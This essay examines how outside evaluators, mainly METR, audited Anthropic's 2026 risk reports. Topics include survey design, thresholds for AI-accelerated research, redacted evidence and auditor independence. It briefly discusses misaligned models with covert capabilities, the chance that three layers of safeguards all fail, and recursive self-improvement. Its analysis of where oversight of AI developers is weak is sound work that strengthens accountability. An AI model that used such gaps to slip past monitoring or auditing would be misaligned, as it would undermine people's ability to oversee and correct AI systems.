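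2. Trace each conclusion to its judgments. For every link in the argument, ask whether it rests on a measurement or on someone's opinion.
3. Recover the original questions and answers. The auditor needs the form as the experts saw it and every reply, not a summary.
4. Check the changes. Find out who changed an answer, and what anyone said to them beforehand.
5. Test the wording. Check whether the available answers could support the conclusion, and whether question and conclusion are about the same thing.
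6. Compare with later evidence. Separate what the developer knew at the time from what came out afterwards.
7. State what could not be seen, and which findings depend on it.

Later evidence comes near the end because an auditor who starts with it and finds that the conclusion was right has little motive to examine the argument. If the argument is bad, the developer may reuse it for the next model and reach a wrong conclusion.

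### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* traced this conclusion to its sources. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers and so couldn't fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields and inferred that the risk was low there too.

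The first step in that argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

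Anthropic reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The individual answers look less tidy:

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 11 | 15 |
| Something higher | 5 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers when it released the model. It explained that these people had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. This was not in the public documents, and METR learned it only through correspondence. Anthropic wrote that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, the person's answer to the question is missing, but Anthropic had counted it as a no.

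The follow-up could also have skewed the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose two of the five had misread the question and thought the chance was below 50%, and two of the other eleven had misread it in the opposite direction. Contacting only the five would change the count from 5 against 11 to 3 against 13, while contacting everyone would leave it at 5 against 11. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure, but it notes that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

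Even 16 immediate and unanimous answers would not have supported "very low", because the lowest option covered everything up to 50%. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Respondents could also read at the start of the survey that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level in its safety policy. The table with the crucial question was for capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated such problems "significant" if they added meaningful uncertainty and "critical" if they would make METR disagree with the key conclusion, and it found none that were critical.

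| Problem | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "<50%" | Significant |
| Employees may be badly calibrated about what AI can do | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people who implied more risk | Minor |
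| The title and labels could have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

Rating the sample size as a minor issue seems right. With 16 unanimous answers from a random sample, up to about 17% of all staff could still disagree, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. But asking more people would measure staff opinion more precisely without showing whether that opinion was correct.

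The fourth problem is the most serious for the future. METR gives the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the research direction. No researcher's whole job would disappear, but AI could advance far faster.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reasons were its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any field where this would be dangerous. Anthropic also privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and the results of its internal monitoring, which METR found useful but not sufficient. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some problems as critical.

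Anthropic could not have based its February conclusion on the months of public use that followed. An audit therefore needs to judge the conclusion and the argument for it separately, as METR did.

On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The first assessed the risk report as it stood. The second dropped two complaints because METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest", which appeared in the survey but not in the risk report. METR published both versions, so both complaints stay on record whatever Anthropic changed. It recommended the original to readers and promised another review if the actual changes affected its opinion.

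### Why METR distrusts self-reports

METR had seen people misjudge how AI affected their work. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

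The slowdown finding is now out of date because the developers used AI tools from early 2025. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) pointed towards a speed-up, but its size was hard to estimate because many developers excluded tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

The trial supports METR's doubts about calibration but also complicates them. The developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. If Anthropic's employees had the same bias, they would have been too ready to say Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, and their low answers would be more reassuring than they look. Nobody knows whether they had it. The developers were judging their own past speed, while Anthropic's staff were predicting what other people could do with a model that some of the staff had hardly used.

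METR still collects self-reports. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work, according to its posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That is more than twenty times as many people as Anthropic asked. A sample that large greatly reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce any error from everyone misjudging AI in the same direction. A timed trial of some of the same people, alongside the survey, would show how large the error is.

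### What Anthropic published in August and what it wrote privately

By August 2026 Anthropic was asking a different question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D among the changes to its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions for meeting it:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
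- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This is much closer to the danger METR described in its review of the February report. It also means readers cannot treat the two risk reports as successive answers to the same question.

Anthropic stated publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors, and added that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that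 "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If Anthropic had thought the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, it should have put the chance that acceleration had passed two at almost 50%. Anthropic thought the true value was probably lower, so its actual probability may have been 30 or 40%. A reader of the public version would have guessed a much lower probability. Publishing the probability would have corrected that impression without revealing research secrets.

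On 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But they found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

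On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

| Date | Statement about the factor of two |
|---|---|
| August 2026, public | Not yet reached |
| August 2026, private | Central estimate just below it, plausibly exceeded |
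| Early November | Threshold may be met imminently |
| 5 November, METR | Threshold plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 10 November | Threshold met, on expected progress |

The last two rows don't conflict, because either an observation or an expectation is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic's statement leaves open whether the pace had already doubled in July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the evidence shows that the threshold has already been crossed.

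A safety policy can sensibly let the expectation of an event trigger a threshold, since a warning after the event is of little use. But the expectation is a judgment, and an auditor should ask who held it, how fast they expected progress to be, and by what date, so that somebody can score it.

### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

Another trap in the wording is the comparison. "Twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as it would be without AI" can have different answers. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's work, reproduces an example with invented data. A quantity used to double every year and now grows ninefold, and without AI it would grow threefold. The two accelerations are

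compared with the past: ln 9 / ln 2 ≈ 3.2

compared with no AI: ln 9 / ln 3 = 2

Anthropic's public statement in August was about the second comparison, but the threshold is mainly about the first. A developer could therefore truthfully write that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research even if that pace had more than doubled.

Verdicts in words need the same treatment. In the section on misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend), Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose a catastrophe by this route requires all three safeguards to fail. On the US intelligence scale, "unlikely" means 20 to 45% and "very unlikely" 5 to 20%. If "somewhat likely" meant the scale's "likely",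 mitigation would fail 20 to 45% of the time. Multiplying the three ranges gives 0.2% to 4%. Anthropic may well mean something else by these words, so an auditor should first ask for its numbers.

### METR's own judgments

The acceleration assessment that METR published the same day needs the same audit as a developer's report. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the METR staff involved shared this judgment, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

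The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic built from many benchmarks, using a design by the research group Epoch AI. The index rose by 15 points per year before October 2025 and by 29 points per year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger.

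METR's second judgment is that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. This matters for the threshold's second condition, and it can be used to calculate the speed-up from AI alone. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, other causes contributed 0.2, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The speed-up from AI is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, the figure that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. If the new pace is really 1.3, the speed-up is 1.2, and if the new pace is 3, the speed-up is 2.1. All three results depend on the 80% estimate, which METR calls subjective and on which Anthropic's own staff had no consensus.

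Other evidence about people's productivity is easy to confuse with evidence about the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial is a good reason to do so. Separately, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

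Cotra tries to connect the two kinds of figure. She argues that to double overall progress with no extra computing power, researchers would have to discover better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. In her simple model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the labour put into it, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because good ideas also get harder to find. Her estimate is close to the employees' figure of 12, but it isn't strong confirmation, because she accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

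The Korean summary reports that METR staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. It counts in their favour that they were not inclined to find one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), was surprised that METR's team had not expected it. He adds that the scores for public models alone are compatible with a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Scores for unreleased models make that interpretation less plausible, so outsiders who followed only product launches lacked some of the most useful data.

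The conclusion can also be tested against the index's rise between October 2026 and October 2027, which should be about 29 points if the faster pace continues, compared with 15 at the old pace. Publishing each team member's forecast of that rise now would give METR's judges a track record on this kind of question.

### What the redactions hide

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

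Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the redacted material is commercially sensitive and could help other labs that want to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it becomes a stronger argument for hiding the evidence the more AI accelerates research. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

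METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers need a second expert who has seen the same material and may interpret it differently, whereas one trustworthy witness would be enough if the evidence were unambiguous. Anthropic could let another evaluator examine METR's full report of about 100 pages on the same terms. Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. METR could also time-stamp a hash of the full report, so that readers could check that the text hasn't been changed if it is ever released.

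Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

### Who controls the auditor

Anthropic's power over METR's publications has varied between reviews. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February risk report, and it kept that right for a review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. When METR (2026) tested the model Claude Mythos 5.1, it drafted the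 summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the result.

The newest arrangement gives METR more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

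| Work by METR | What METR could see | Anthropic's control |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | Supplementary documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, did neither |
| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit the text |
| Review of the August section on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, did neither |
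| Acceleration assessment | Training metrics, scores of unreleased models, interviews, each on request | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team | Similar to an employee | No veto, some redactions |

The reviews without redactions were based on less sensitive material, so their lack of redactions is weak evidence of openness. A company's veto over publication matters even when unused, because the public sees only the reviews that the company let through. For the February report, Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

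*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some people from those companies. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

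Under Anthropic's own, narrower criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria don't cover friendship, which an expert elicitation would at least record as an interest. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment, though it worked on Anthropic's devices and used the company's models for free to analyse the data.

METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge that it is captive. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence in February was inadequate, and that the public report in August played down the acceleration. But Gyges has a point about METR's authority. METR had to request each item for the acceleration assessment, and Anthropic refused a few requests. The agreement also included a check of how Anthropic allocates its computing power, but Anthropic removed it from the scope partway through, which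 METR could report but not prevent.

A developer would find it harder to restrict an auditor it did not appoint. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. That report does include Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes, but a developer's own model should not count as an outside auditor.

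### The auditors due by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. This sets a deadline for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic describes the accord's pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators".

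Auditing a risk report can mean checking whether the company followed its own procedures, as an accounting auditor might, or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Anthropic's February survey could have passed the first kind of check, since the company ran the survey, followed up on the surprising answers and wrote down the result. To find the flaw, someone had to ask whether "<50%" could support "very low". Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

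The first auditors may also start work a month before they know what to check against, because minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. METR has mostly worked unpaid, but a company that hires an auditor usually pays it and can decline to hire it again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they are subject to legal rules on independence that don't yet exist for AI auditors.

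Until such rules exist, the contracts matter most. A regulator or investor could ask each of the six companies whether its contract lets the auditor publish without a veto and requires the auditor to list every redaction that affected a finding and disclose any change of scope. The contract should also entitle the auditor to see raw answers and speak to the people who gave them. For the February report, public documents showed that five people had first given a higher answer, but only private correspondence revealed that one of them had never directly answered the question.
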